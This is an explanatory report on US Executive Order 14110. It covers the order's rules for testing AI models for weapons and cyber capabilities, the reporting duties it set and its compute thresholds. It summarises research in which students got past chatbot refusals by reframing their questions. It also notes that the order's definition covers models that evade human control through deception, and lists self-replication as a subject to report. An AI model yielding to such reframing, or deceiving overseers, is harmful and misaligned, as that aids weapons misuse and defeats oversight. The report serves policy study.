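# Executive Order 14110 (2023) and the testing of AI models for dangerous capabilities

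## What was Executive Order 14110, and why did it call for tests of dangerous capabilities?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The order filled 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and covered many subjects, including jobs, civil rights and privacy. Its testing provisions were meant to help the federal government find out, ideally before the public could use a powerful AI model, whether the model could help someone build a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon or attack computer networks. Such an ability is called a dangerous capability, which is something a model can do that would materially help a person cause serious harm.

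### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to executive branch agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes the power as widely accepted. Presidents have used it for major matters, such as barring racial discrimination in the armed forces, and minor ones, such as telling agencies to review their customer service.

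An executive order has legal force only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president the power to issue it. Article II of the Constitution puts the president at the head of the executive branch, so a president can tell the Secretary of Commerce to write testing guidelines without anyone else's approval. But the president cannot make a private company hand over its test results unless an act of Congress allows it. Order 14110 based its reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute.

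Executive orders are also easy to undo, and Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. A later president can generally revoke an order at will, and Congress can cancel the effect of any order that rests on power it delegated.

### Evaluation, benchmark, red-teaming, uplift

An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can or will do. Different ways of running one can give quite different results for the same model.

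A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a company that wants to know how good its chatbot is at fixing bicycles could write 200 multiple-choice questions about gears and brakes and count the chatbot's right answers. A score of 170 can be compared with another model's 120 because both models faced the same questions, and the company can easily rerun the test whenever it changes the model.

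Or the company could hire three mechanics to play the adversary. They would rephrase questions that the chatbot had refused to answer, pretend to be instructors, and steer it toward a repair that leaves the brakes loose. This is called red-teaming. The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text of the order, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". Good red-teamers find problems that nobody thought to put in a question set. But three other mechanics might find different problems, which makes it hard to compare models this way.

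Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they already had. To measure it, the company could ask 40 beginners to fix a bicycle with broken gears, letting all of them use manuals and a search engine but giving only 20 the chatbot. If 12 of those 20 succeed and 10 of the others do, the uplift is 10 percentage points, although chance could easily produce that gap in groups this small. A chatbot with an excellent benchmark score may give no uplift, because the manuals already had the answers or because the beginners lacked hands-on skill rather than knowledge. For weapons, uplift is the measure closest to what officials wanted to know, but it is slow and expensive to obtain.

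### From company promises to a federal order

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. One of the three topics was how to evaluate the safety and security of AI systems, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* (2023).

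Eleven weeks later those companies, together with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, accepted the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised internal and external red-teaming of new models, with significant attention to whether a model lowered the barriers to biological, chemical or radiological weapons and whether it could help people find and exploit software flaws. They also promised to publish reports on their safety evaluations, leaving out anything that would be irresponsible to disclose.

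The promises applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, so they did not cover GPT-4 or Claude 2. They were also voluntary, and companies faced no penalty for breaking them. In the same document, the White House acknowledged that the testing methods were not ready, describing model evaluation and red-teaming as "an open area of scientific inquiry".

Officials presented the commitments as a stopgap. The administration was already drafting an executive order when it announced them on 21 July, as its fact sheet shows (copied in the policy archive AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023)). Eight more companies joined on 12 September, and the White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the commitments "an important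 bridge to government action".

### The evidence in 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) describes an early round of weapons-related testing. The company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50 to test the model. For nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, the testers researched a set of questions using both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. They finished sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours and with no loss of accuracy.

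OpenAI concluded that access to the model alone was not enough to build a weapon, since an attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment that are hard to get. Many answers were wrong or too vague to use, and longer answers were more likely to contain errors. The testers were recruited for their expertise. A novice, less able to spot bad answers, might have followed them and lost the hours the model had saved. The results on cyberattacks were weaker still. GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but did poorly at building ways to exploit them. OpenAI added that its red-teaming was "not a comprehensive evaluation" and that its way of finding testers probably favored risks that academics and AI firms were already thinking about.

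In July, Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reported on six months of similar work in biology. The company and leading biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning its model through a secure interface without the public version's monitoring tools. The model seldom produced expert-level detail in most areas but often did in some, and larger models appeared more capable. Anthropic judged the model's help to an attacker to be "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and worried that the risk could become real within two to three years if developers did nothing.

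These were the opinions of well-informed people, and outsiders could do little to check them. Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive to publish. It also said it still wanted to run an experiment comparing language models with search engines, so its claim that the models had an advantage over the internet rested on expert judgment.

Some of this work reached officials directly. Anthropic was briefing the government on its findings. Rocco Casagrande, executive chair of Gryphon Scientific, a firm that specialized in biological risk, told a Senate forum in December 2023 that the firm had done red-teaming and built evaluations with AI developers since February (Casagrande, 2023, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*). By August 2024 he had also carried a dozen test tubes into a White House briefing. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession*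 (2024), the tubes held ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) tested chatbots with beginners, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had relied on experts. In a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), three groups of three or four people without advanced scientific training had one hour to see whether chatbots, GPT-4 and Google's Bard among them, would help them cause a pandemic. The groups obtained the names of four viruses that experts regard as serious pandemic threats, an explanation of how laboratories can produce such viruses, and advice on suppliers and on outsourcing work beyond their skills. Two groups got past occasional refusals with tricks that anyone could find online. The third framed its questions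 as concern about laboratory leaks and met no refusals.

Soice and colleagues claimed in the paper's abstract that language models will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them. In the methods section, they more modestly described their work as "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". No group worked without a chatbot, so there is no way to tell what the students would have found in an hour with a search engine alone. The students could also run searches on their own devices during the exercise, and they had heard experts discuss biological risk beforehand. Soice and colleagues conceded that chatbots could not yet take a beginner all the way to a pandemic. They judged smallpox, one of the four viruses, to be out of reach for non-scientists, though it would certainly cause a pandemic if released.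 They thought the more accessible viruses were unlikely to cause one even after a deliberate release. They still found the result alarming enough to ask that outside specialists evaluate every new language model larger than GPT-3, a model from 2020, before its release to the public.

Sandbrink (2023), a researcher at Oxford, commented on the missing control group in a version of *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* revised after the order came out. Sandbrink called the risks "still largely speculative" and left open whether the language models of the time taught dangerous biology better than a search engine did.

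The paper's main contribution is a distinction between two kinds of tool. Language models might make misuse easier by bringing existing knowledge to more people. Sandbrink's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult whose biological weapons program failed. Its lead scientist, a trained virologist, apparently did not grasp the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. A chatbot could have explained that, but it would have helped much less with the manual skill that laboratory work demands. Biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help scientists design proteins, might increase the maximum possible harm by letting already skilled groups make something worse than nature has produced. Testing a chatbot with questions reveals almost nothing about this second danger. Many design tools were also free to download, and some came from universities rather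 than the companies that had signed commitments at the White House.

### The case for testing anyway

None of this showed that a model on the market in 2023 could enable a catastrophe, and leading advocates of regulation agreed. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Frontier AI Regulation* that deployed models did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. Their argument was about future models. New abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, and developers may miss them. Determined users get around safeguards. A released model is also very hard to take back. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted its parameters on several websites. If officials waited until a model had done harm, copies of it would already be beyond their control. On this view, weak evidence of danger was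 a reason to test, because nobody had yet searched thoroughly for dangerous capabilities.

Anderljung and colleagues considered self-regulation a useful but insufficient first step. They wanted government to help set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and have some means of enforcement. They suggested using training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to identify the models that needed oversight, and mentioned a figure of 10^26, which the order also uses. The order's list of serious risks is also close to theirs, including the evasion of human control by deception or obfuscation. But the paper was revised in November 2023, after the order was issued, so the similarity alone doesn't show which text borrowed from the other.

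*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper from May whose contributors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, described what the tests might look like. It distinguished whether a model is capable of extreme harm from whether it tends to use its capabilities harmfully. For the first, it listed nine capabilities to look for, including cyber-offense and weapons acquisition. It proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it acted against its developers' intentions. Developers would test weaker models before a large training run, then test the new model at intervals during the run and both before and after release. Governments could set up a formal process for reporting the results and require outside audits.

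The weakness of this approach was that tests can miss dangerous capabilities. Shevlane and colleagues warned that evaluation was "not a panacea" and acknowledged that evaluators cannot foresee every route to harm. A model may also have abilities that nobody has yet discovered. GPT-3, for example, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step improved its performance considerably. A test that finds no danger can also give people false confidence that a model is safe.

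Anderljung and colleagues found that existing tests for dangerous capabilities consisted largely of red-teaming and other methods improvised for each case. They wanted tests that were standardized, objective and strongly indicative of real danger. They also argued that a capability should count as dangerous only if it significantly raised the risk of harm above what people could do without the model. Among the published tests, only OpenAI's comparison with search engines had come near this standard, known as uplift. They cautioned that rules made too early could lock in poor methods and burden safety research. In October 2023, the month of the order, Anthropic published a post on how hard it was to build robust and reliable evaluations, a point it repeated later in *Red teaming and model evaluations*.

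Section 2(a) of the order still made such evaluations federal policy. It says that AI must be safe and secure, and that this requires "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems". Of these four qualities, testing in 2023 most clearly lacked repeatability and standardization. The section also calls for ways to understand and reduce the risks of AI systems before anyone uses them, and lists biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among the most pressing security risks. It directs this policy at agencies but leaves specific tests and deadlines to section 4.

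## What did the order say must be tested, and by whom?

In section 4 of the order, Biden gave particular officials tasks to carry out this policy, nearly all with deadlines. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024), a Congressional Research Service guide, lists 27 requirements in that section, involving more than 30 federal entities. Some concern other matters, such as labels for AI-generated images. The table shows the eight most directly related to dangerous capabilities, with deadlines converted from the order's day counts to dates.

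The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and standards for industry. The order calls a large, general model a "dual-use foundation model" if it performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose serious security risks.

| Clause | Who had to act | Duty | Hazards named | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
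| 4.1(a)(i)(C) | Commerce Department, through NIST | Launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities | Cybersecurity and biosecurity, as examples | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.1(a)(ii) | Commerce Department, through NIST | Write red-teaming guidelines for developers and help make testbeds available | None | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.1(b) | Energy Department | Develop and carry out a plan for model evaluation tools and testbeds | Nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure, energy security | 26 July 2024 |
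| 4.2(a)(i)(C) | Commerce Department | Require developers of dual-use foundation models to report red-teaming results | Before NIST guidance: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and exploits, influence on real or virtual events, self-replication | 28 January 2024 |
| 4.4(a)(i) | Department of Homeland Security | Evaluate how people could misuse AI to make weapons, and report to the president | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, with a focus on biological | 27 April 2024 |
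| 4.4(a)(ii) | Defense Department | Contract with the National Academies for a study of AI and biosecurity | Biological | 27 February 2024 (for the contract) |
| 4.6 | Commerce Department, through its telecommunications agency | Consult the public and report to the president on models that anyone can download | Removal of safeguards | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.8 | National security adviser and deputy chief of staff for policy | Submit a proposed national security memorandum on AI | Use of AI by adversaries | 26 July 2024 |

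Only clause 4.2(a)(i)(C) led to a duty for private companies. The other seven directed officials to write, build, study or consult.

### Benchmarks and red-teaming guidelines

The benchmark clause gave NIST nine months to start work but set no deadline for finishing it. The Federal Register text calls for "launching an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks", so NIST could meet the nine-month deadline without producing any benchmarks. NIST's chief AI advisor described the task the same way in a list of due dates six weeks before the deadline (Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*).

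The benchmarks were to focus on abilities that could make AI harmful, "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity". These two areas were only examples, so NIST could cover others, and it did. In a request for public comment that December, NIST (2023) asked for ways to measure whether AI worsened chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and whether it helped malicious hackers. It also asked about biased data, effects on equity and human rights, and how well people and AI systems work together. Few of these topics have much to do with weapons, and with so wide a list NIST could work hard for nine months without getting to a biology test.

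In the same request, NIST asked about useful methods that the order lacks, namely comparing AI systems with existing practice and running randomized controlled trials with human subjects. Such trials are the usual way to measure uplift.

Clause 4.1(a)(ii) directed NIST to write guidelines that would "enable" developers, especially those of dual-use foundation models, to carry out red-teaming. The clause did not name any hazard to test for, and a developer who ignored the guidelines would not have violated it. Much remained unsettled, and NIST asked the public who should sit on a red team, in what order the team should work, and whether small organizations could afford red-teaming. It also asked whether to test the model, the whole system built around it, or a particular deployment. That choice can change the result, since a chatbot with its filters switched on may refuse a question that the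 underlying model would answer.

NIST was also to work with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation on testbeds, which the order defines as facilities or mechanisms for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing". If the testbeds worked as intended, they would help make testing repeatable, which it was not in 2023. The guidelines did not cover AI used as a component of a national security system, which was left to the memorandum in clause 4.8.

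### The Energy Department's tools

Clause 4.1(b) has the longest list of hazards, and it required the Energy Department to build tests rather than write advice for others. The department is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons and oversees 17 national laboratories, so it already employed people who could judge whether a chatbot's answer about enriching uranium was dangerous. The tests had to cover at least the six kinds of threat in the table. They also had to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do, so that new models would not quickly make them obsolete. The department also had to develop guardrails, which are measures to reduce the risks its tests found.

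The Energy Secretary could do this work "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". The order doesn't explain the restriction, but a plausible reason is that people must collect weapons knowledge before they can write a good test of it.

The order does not specify how dangerous an output must be. The tools were to evaluate whether a model could generate outputs that "may represent" a threat or hazard. By that standard, a model that recited a passage from a public textbook on toxic chemicals could count as hazardous, even if it gave an attacker no new help. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model comes closer to requiring such help, or uplift, because it refers to "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts". But neither passage specifies a baseline for comparison, such as a search engine or a library, and the order does not explain how evaluators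 should combine the two standards.

The July deadline applied to the plan, and the order set no date for the tools. The department had to carry out the plan only as far as the law and "available appropriations" allowed, and section 13(b) applied the same funding limit to the whole order. A president cannot fund such work without Congress. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, written the day after the signing, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani doubted that agencies had the money and expertise for many of their tasks. They pointed to a 2020 order that had given agencies an easier task, publishing inventories of how they used AI. Three years later, compliance was uneven and inadequate.

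### Test results from companies

Under clause 4.2(a)(i)(C), the Commerce Secretary had to make companies report how their dual-use foundation models performed in red-teaming based on NIST's guidance. But the reporting requirement was due in January 2024 and the guidance in July. To fill the gap of six months, the order set an interim rule. Until NIST had produced its guidance, companies had to include the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects:

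- lowering the barrier to the development, acquisition and use of biological weapons by non-state actors
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility of self-replication or propagation, in which a model copies itself or spreads

They also had to describe the measures they had taken in response.

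The order required companies to report the results of tests they had run, so a company that had run none had no results to report. This could have favored companies that looked less closely, since a company had to tell the government about a problem only if it found one. The danger was smaller for the fifteen companies that had accepted the White House's voluntary commitments, because they had already promised to red-team their major new models, while newcomers had made no such promise. When the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, it kept the phrase about testing "that the company has conducted" (Federal Register, 2024).

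It is less clear what the order would have required once the guidance existed. The clause calls for "the results of any developed dual-use foundation model's performance" in relevant red-teaming. This could mean results for every such model, which would imply that the company had to test each one, or only results from whatever tests the company chose to run under NIST's guidance. Narayanan and colleagues read it the second way, writing that developers had to report the safety evaluations "that they performed".

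The interim list closely follows the one in the White House's July commitments, which helps explain the odd phrase about influencing "real or virtual events". The matching item in the July list is "system interaction and tool use, including the capacity to control physical systems". The drafters therefore probably had in mind a model that operates other software or machinery, although the phrase on its own sounds like a reference to propaganda.

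The July list also covered chemical and radiological risks, and societal risks such as bias, all of which the order's interim list omits. The only weapons on the interim list are biological ones, and only in the hands of non-state actors. A company whose red team had found that its model could help someone make a nerve agent therefore had no explicit duty to report it during the interim period. Yet chemical weapons appear in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, in the Energy Department's clause and in the clause for Homeland Security. The order does not explain why the interim list leaves them out. The omission may reflect the drafters' greater worry about biology, which is also the stated focus of clause 4.4. Commerce could perhaps have asked for more, since under the interim reporting clause a company's description "shall include" the listed results but is not limited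 to them.

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model covers models that evade human control through deception or obfuscation, but no testing clause in section 4 mentions deception. The closest item is self-replication, but a model could deceive its overseers without copying itself.

Narayanan and colleagues also objected that the order mentioned only red-teaming, which is just one part of evaluating a model. If a company gave its model 500 multiple-choice questions on virology and recorded the score, the order's broad definition of red-teaming might cover that quiz. But the order also describes red-teaming as mostly the work of dedicated teams using adversarial methods, so the company could argue that the score was not a red-teaming result.

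### Language models and the cyber-defense pilots

Clause 4.3(b) required the Defense Department, for national security systems, and the Department of Homeland Security, for other federal systems, to test and deploy AI that could help find and repair vulnerabilities in important government software. Each had to complete a pilot project by 27 April 2024. By 26 July, each had to report the flaws it had found and fixed this way and any lessons about evaluating such tools. The same ability can be dangerous, depending largely on who uses it and whether the flaws get repaired, and companies had to report on it if their red teams had tested for it.

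These pilots are the only place in section 4 where the order mentions "large-language models", the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The evaluation clauses use the wider terms AI models, AI capabilities or dual-use foundation models. The wider wording matters most in biology, because questioning a chatbot would not detect the danger that Sandbrink saw in biological design tools. The general clauses allow such tools to be tested, and clause 4.4(a)(ii) specifically includes "generative AI models trained on biological data".

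Clause 4.3(a) required agencies that oversee critical infrastructure to assess, by 28 January 2024 and every year after, whether using AI could make systems such as power grids more vulnerable to failure or attack. The agencies had to examine how operators used AI, but did not have to test what a model could do for an attacker.

### Weapons studies and synthetic DNA

Clause 4.4(a)(i) gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate the potential for AI to be misused to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and to consider how AI could counter them. To judge what models could do, the department was to consult experts from the Energy Department, private AI laboratories, universities and outside evaluators. The clause did not require the department to run its own tests or require any company to give it access to a model.

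The resulting report to the president was to identify which types of model might pose these risks and recommend ways to regulate or oversee the training, deployment, publication or use of those models, "including requirements for safety evaluations". The order therefore left open whether testing should be compulsory and asked for advice on it.

The order required the Defense Department to hire the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that advises the government on science, to study how AI could increase biological risks and how it could reduce them. The department had to sign the contract by February, but the order set no deadline for the study. The Academies also had to consider whether training generative models on data held or funded by the government, especially data from studies of pathogens, could be dangerous.

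Clause 4.4(b) of the order covered biological materials rather than AI models. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence may need to order synthetic DNA or RNA, and a supplier can check both the sequence and the customer. The White House science office had until 27 April 2024 to set up a framework for this screening. The Department of Homeland Security then had 180 days, until 24 October 2024 according to Harris and Jaikaran, to develop a way to evaluate and stress-test the screening systems. Agencies that fund life-science research were to make their grantees buy from suppliers that followed the framework.

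Narayanan and colleagues welcomed this part. They argued that biological risks existed before chatbots and that it may be far more feasible to control the supply of materials than access to AI. A screening test also gives a clearer result than a chatbot evaluation, because an inspector can order a forbidden sequence and see whether the supplier ships it. However, the test cannot show what someone could learn from a model, and it does not address attacks that need no synthetic DNA.

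### Open models, federal data and the national security memorandum

Clause 4.6 covered dual-use foundation models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter their numerical parameters. It required no tests of these models. The Commerce Department was to ask companies, academics and the public about the models' risks and benefits, then report to the president with policy recommendations. The main risk named in the clause was that users can remove a model's safeguards or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Fine-tuning also limits what any test before release can establish, because users may run a different version from the one the developer tested.

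Clause 4.7 required agencies to examine their own data. A council of federal data officers had until 26 July 2024 to write guidelines for spotting data whose release could help people develop weapons or autonomous cyberattacks. The agencies then had 180 days to review their data, including how someone could use it to train AI systems. Harris and Jaikaran calculated that this deadline fell on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump revoked the order.

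The memorandum in clause 4.8 was to govern AI in military, intelligence and other national security systems. It had to give guidance on checking and managing the risks of these systems, at least where they might affect people's rights or safety, and direct action against adversaries' use of AI. The clause does not list capabilities to test for and leaves that choice to the officials drafting the memorandum.

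### What the order left out

The order did not define what test score or finding would make a model too dangerous to release, and it did not direct NIST to do so. Developers did not need a license to train or release a model, and no agency had to approve a release. Companies had to report on planned and ongoing training, so officials might learn about a model while it was still in development. But the order gave officials no power to delay the model, even if the company reported an alarming test result to the Commerce Department.

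President Biden described much stricter requirements than the testing clauses contain. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he said that he would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used", and that they would have to share "rigorous independent test results". The testing clauses do not require proof of safety or independent testers. *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a White House fact sheet from the same day, said that companies "must share the results of all red-team safety tests" and that the measures would ensure that systems were safe before companies made them public. The interim rule covered tests on four subjects rather than all tests, and reporting results does not ensure that a model is safe.

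The order also did not require companies to tell the public anything. Their reports went to the government, and Narayanan and colleagues called the lack of transparency requirements "glaring". The voluntary commitments went further on this point, because companies promised to publish reports.

These critics were still glad that the order did not require licenses. They argued that as training gets cheaper, more people can build a model of any given ability, so a licensing system would need increasingly intrusive global surveillance to catch them all. They also opposed making developers liable for what users did with their models, arguing that serious liability would effectively ban releasing model weights. They thought reporting could at least give the government a better overall picture of the risks, but noted that it might also lead to licensing. Anderljung and colleagues had wanted enforceable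 safety standards as well as reporting.

A pass mark would have been hard to defend in October 2023. Officials would have had to choose a cutoff for tests that had not yet been standardized, and a poor choice could have cleared a dangerous model or blocked a harmless one. But while officials waited for better tests, companies could keep releasing stronger models. At the signing, Biden called the order "bold action" but said "we still need Congress to act".

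## Which models did the order cover?

Only companies working on "potential dual-use foundation models" had to report red-teaming results. Section 3(k) of Executive Order 14110 defines these models mainly by their capabilities. Capabilities are hard to know before a model exists, so section 4.2(b) added a temporary rule based on training compute. The rule's threshold for general models, 10^26 arithmetic operations, is still used in state law, although the order is no longer in effect.

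### The definition in section 3(k)

A dual-use foundation model had to meet five conditions:

- It learned from broad data.
- It generally used self-supervision, which means learning by predicting parts of the data, such as the next word in a text, without labels written by people.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.
- It was applicable across a wide range of contexts.
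- It performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety.

The first four conditions describe a large, general model, and the leading chatbots of 2023 probably met them. The fifth is about danger, and the order gives three examples. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets. It might also evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. The order introduces these examples with "such as", so a model that posed some other serious risk could also qualify.

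The weapons example mentions only non-experts. A model that helped an experienced virologist make a more harmful virus, as Sandbrink feared biological design tools might, would have to qualify under the general wording.

The phrase "could be easily modified" extends the definition to models that are harmless as released. A chatbot trained to refuse questions about nerve agents would still count if a user with access to its parameters could undo that training in an afternoon. The definition also covers models released with technical safeguards, such as filters, that are meant to stop users from exploiting dangerous capabilities. The order does not specify how much time, money or skill an "easy" modification may take.

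### Why the order needed a stand-in

A company could find out whether its model met the fifth condition only by training the model and testing it well. But the order also required reports on planned and ongoing training, before there was a trained model to test. And a company that tested carelessly could sincerely believe that its model was not dangerous enough to be covered.

Section 4.2(b) therefore told the Commerce Secretary to define technical conditions for the models and computing clusters that companies had to report, and to update them regularly. Until then, the reporting rules applied to:

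- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data center with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI and internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second

The figures for models are totals, like the distance a car has traveled, and the figure for clusters is a rate, like its speed.

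Commerce proposed permanent reporting conditions in September 2024. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the proposal kept the 10^26-operation threshold for models and the minimum computing speed for clusters, but raised the clusters' minimum connection speed to 300 gigabits per second. It had no separate threshold for biological models.

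### How much is 10^26 operations?

For most language models, training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The factor is six because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

A model with one trillion parameters therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 operations per token, and reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. A model with 20 billion parameters, near the bottom of the order's definition, would need more than 800 trillion tokens. In practice, the compute threshold excluded the smaller models that the definition could include.

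The threshold also excluded every model known at the time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, about a fifth of the threshold. Its estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is 3.8 × 10^25. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model over 10^26, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). The paper estimates that the computing for such a model would cost about $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

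A cluster at the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at its theoretical maximum, would train a model that takes 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs waste much of a cluster's capacity while chips wait for data or for one another. At 40 percent utilization, the same run would take about 29 days. Such a cluster was huge for 2023. It would need about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which can each perform 312 trillion operations per second.

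The thresholds for models and clusters applied independently. A cluster with half the threshold capacity could train a model using 10^26 operations in 58 days at 40 percent utilization. The company would have to report the model, even though the cluster's owner would not have to report the cluster.

Data centers soon exceeded these figures. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest data center could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Each run takes 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so this is enough computing power to train four models a month at the order's threshold.

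### Biological models

The order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which are strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or the building blocks of proteins. This threshold was 10^23 operations, one-thousandth of the general one. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach it after training on about 170 billion tokens. A cluster at the order's threshold for computing clusters could do this training in 17 minutes at its theoretical maximum speed, or 42 minutes at 40 percent utilization. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the computing would cost about $70,000.

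Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found one model above this threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B. Researchers at Tsinghua University and BioMap Research, a Chinese biotechnology company, trained the 100-billion-parameter model on one trillion protein tokens. The training took about 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the threshold. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Compute for such models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, so on that trend several projects would have crossed the threshold within about a year.

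These biological models probably do not fit the order's definition. It covers models trained on broad data and applicable across a wide range of contexts, which hardly describes a model trained only on protein sequences to predict the shapes of proteins. Most are also far too small. A later Epoch AI survey of 1,196 biological models released since September 2024 found that most had between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Evo 2, one of the largest, has 40 billion.

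The more sensible reading is that the interim thresholds temporarily replaced the definition, since section 4.2(b) required compliance for "any model" above them. If a model also had to meet the definition, the biological threshold would have applied to almost nothing. But only "companies" had to report on models, whereas individuals and other organizations also had to report computing clusters. The later survey found that universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models.

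Epoch AI also found a gap in the biological threshold, which covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. Meta's Galactica, a language model with 120 billion parameters, used more than 10^23 operations and was trained partly on databases of proteins and genes. Most of its training data was text, so it probably fell outside the biological threshold, and it was far below the general one. A model trained with 10^25 operations could learn from all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences without triggering either threshold. It might then match or outperform smaller models that developers did have to report.

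Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds in general, were unsure whether one made sense in biology. Researchers had little evidence that specialized biological tools improve predictably with more compute, and the quality of the training data seemed to matter much more. Such tools also need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover a great many developers. In its later survey, Epoch AI concluded that data limits progress in biological AI more than compute does, and that compute might matter even less for abilities relevant to misuse.

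### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk" even for general models. More compute usually improves a model's predictions, better predictions usually make the model more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. These links are imperfect, and harm also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society is defended.

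Heim and Koessler still consider compute the best available first filter. A developer can estimate it before training begins and calculate it easily afterwards. Owners of data centers can check it without seeing a company's code or data. With a given training method, a developer cannot cut compute without making the model less capable. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Measured capabilities would be a better guide to danger, but regulators cannot measure them early enough to decide whom to watch. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny, then using evaluations to determine what safety measures those models need.

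In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called thresholds of this kind "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She objected that no government had justified the number it chose. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody could say whether 10^26 was right. Some known problems, such as toxic output and the leaking of memorized personal data, get worse as models grow but already appear in models far below the threshold.

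Hooker also argued that better data and training methods increasingly make up for size. Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. This example is weaker than it looks because it compares parameters rather than compute. By the formula above, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses more compute than one with 176 billion trained on 600 billion tokens. Her wider point about training methods doesn't depend on this example, and Heim and Koessler agree that a fixed amount of compute produces more capable models every year.

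Hooker proposed a threshold that would automatically move to cover a set percentage of each year's models, combined with an index of several risk measures. The order had already partly addressed her objection to fixed numbers by calling for regular updates, but Commerce's proposal eleven months after the order kept the same number.

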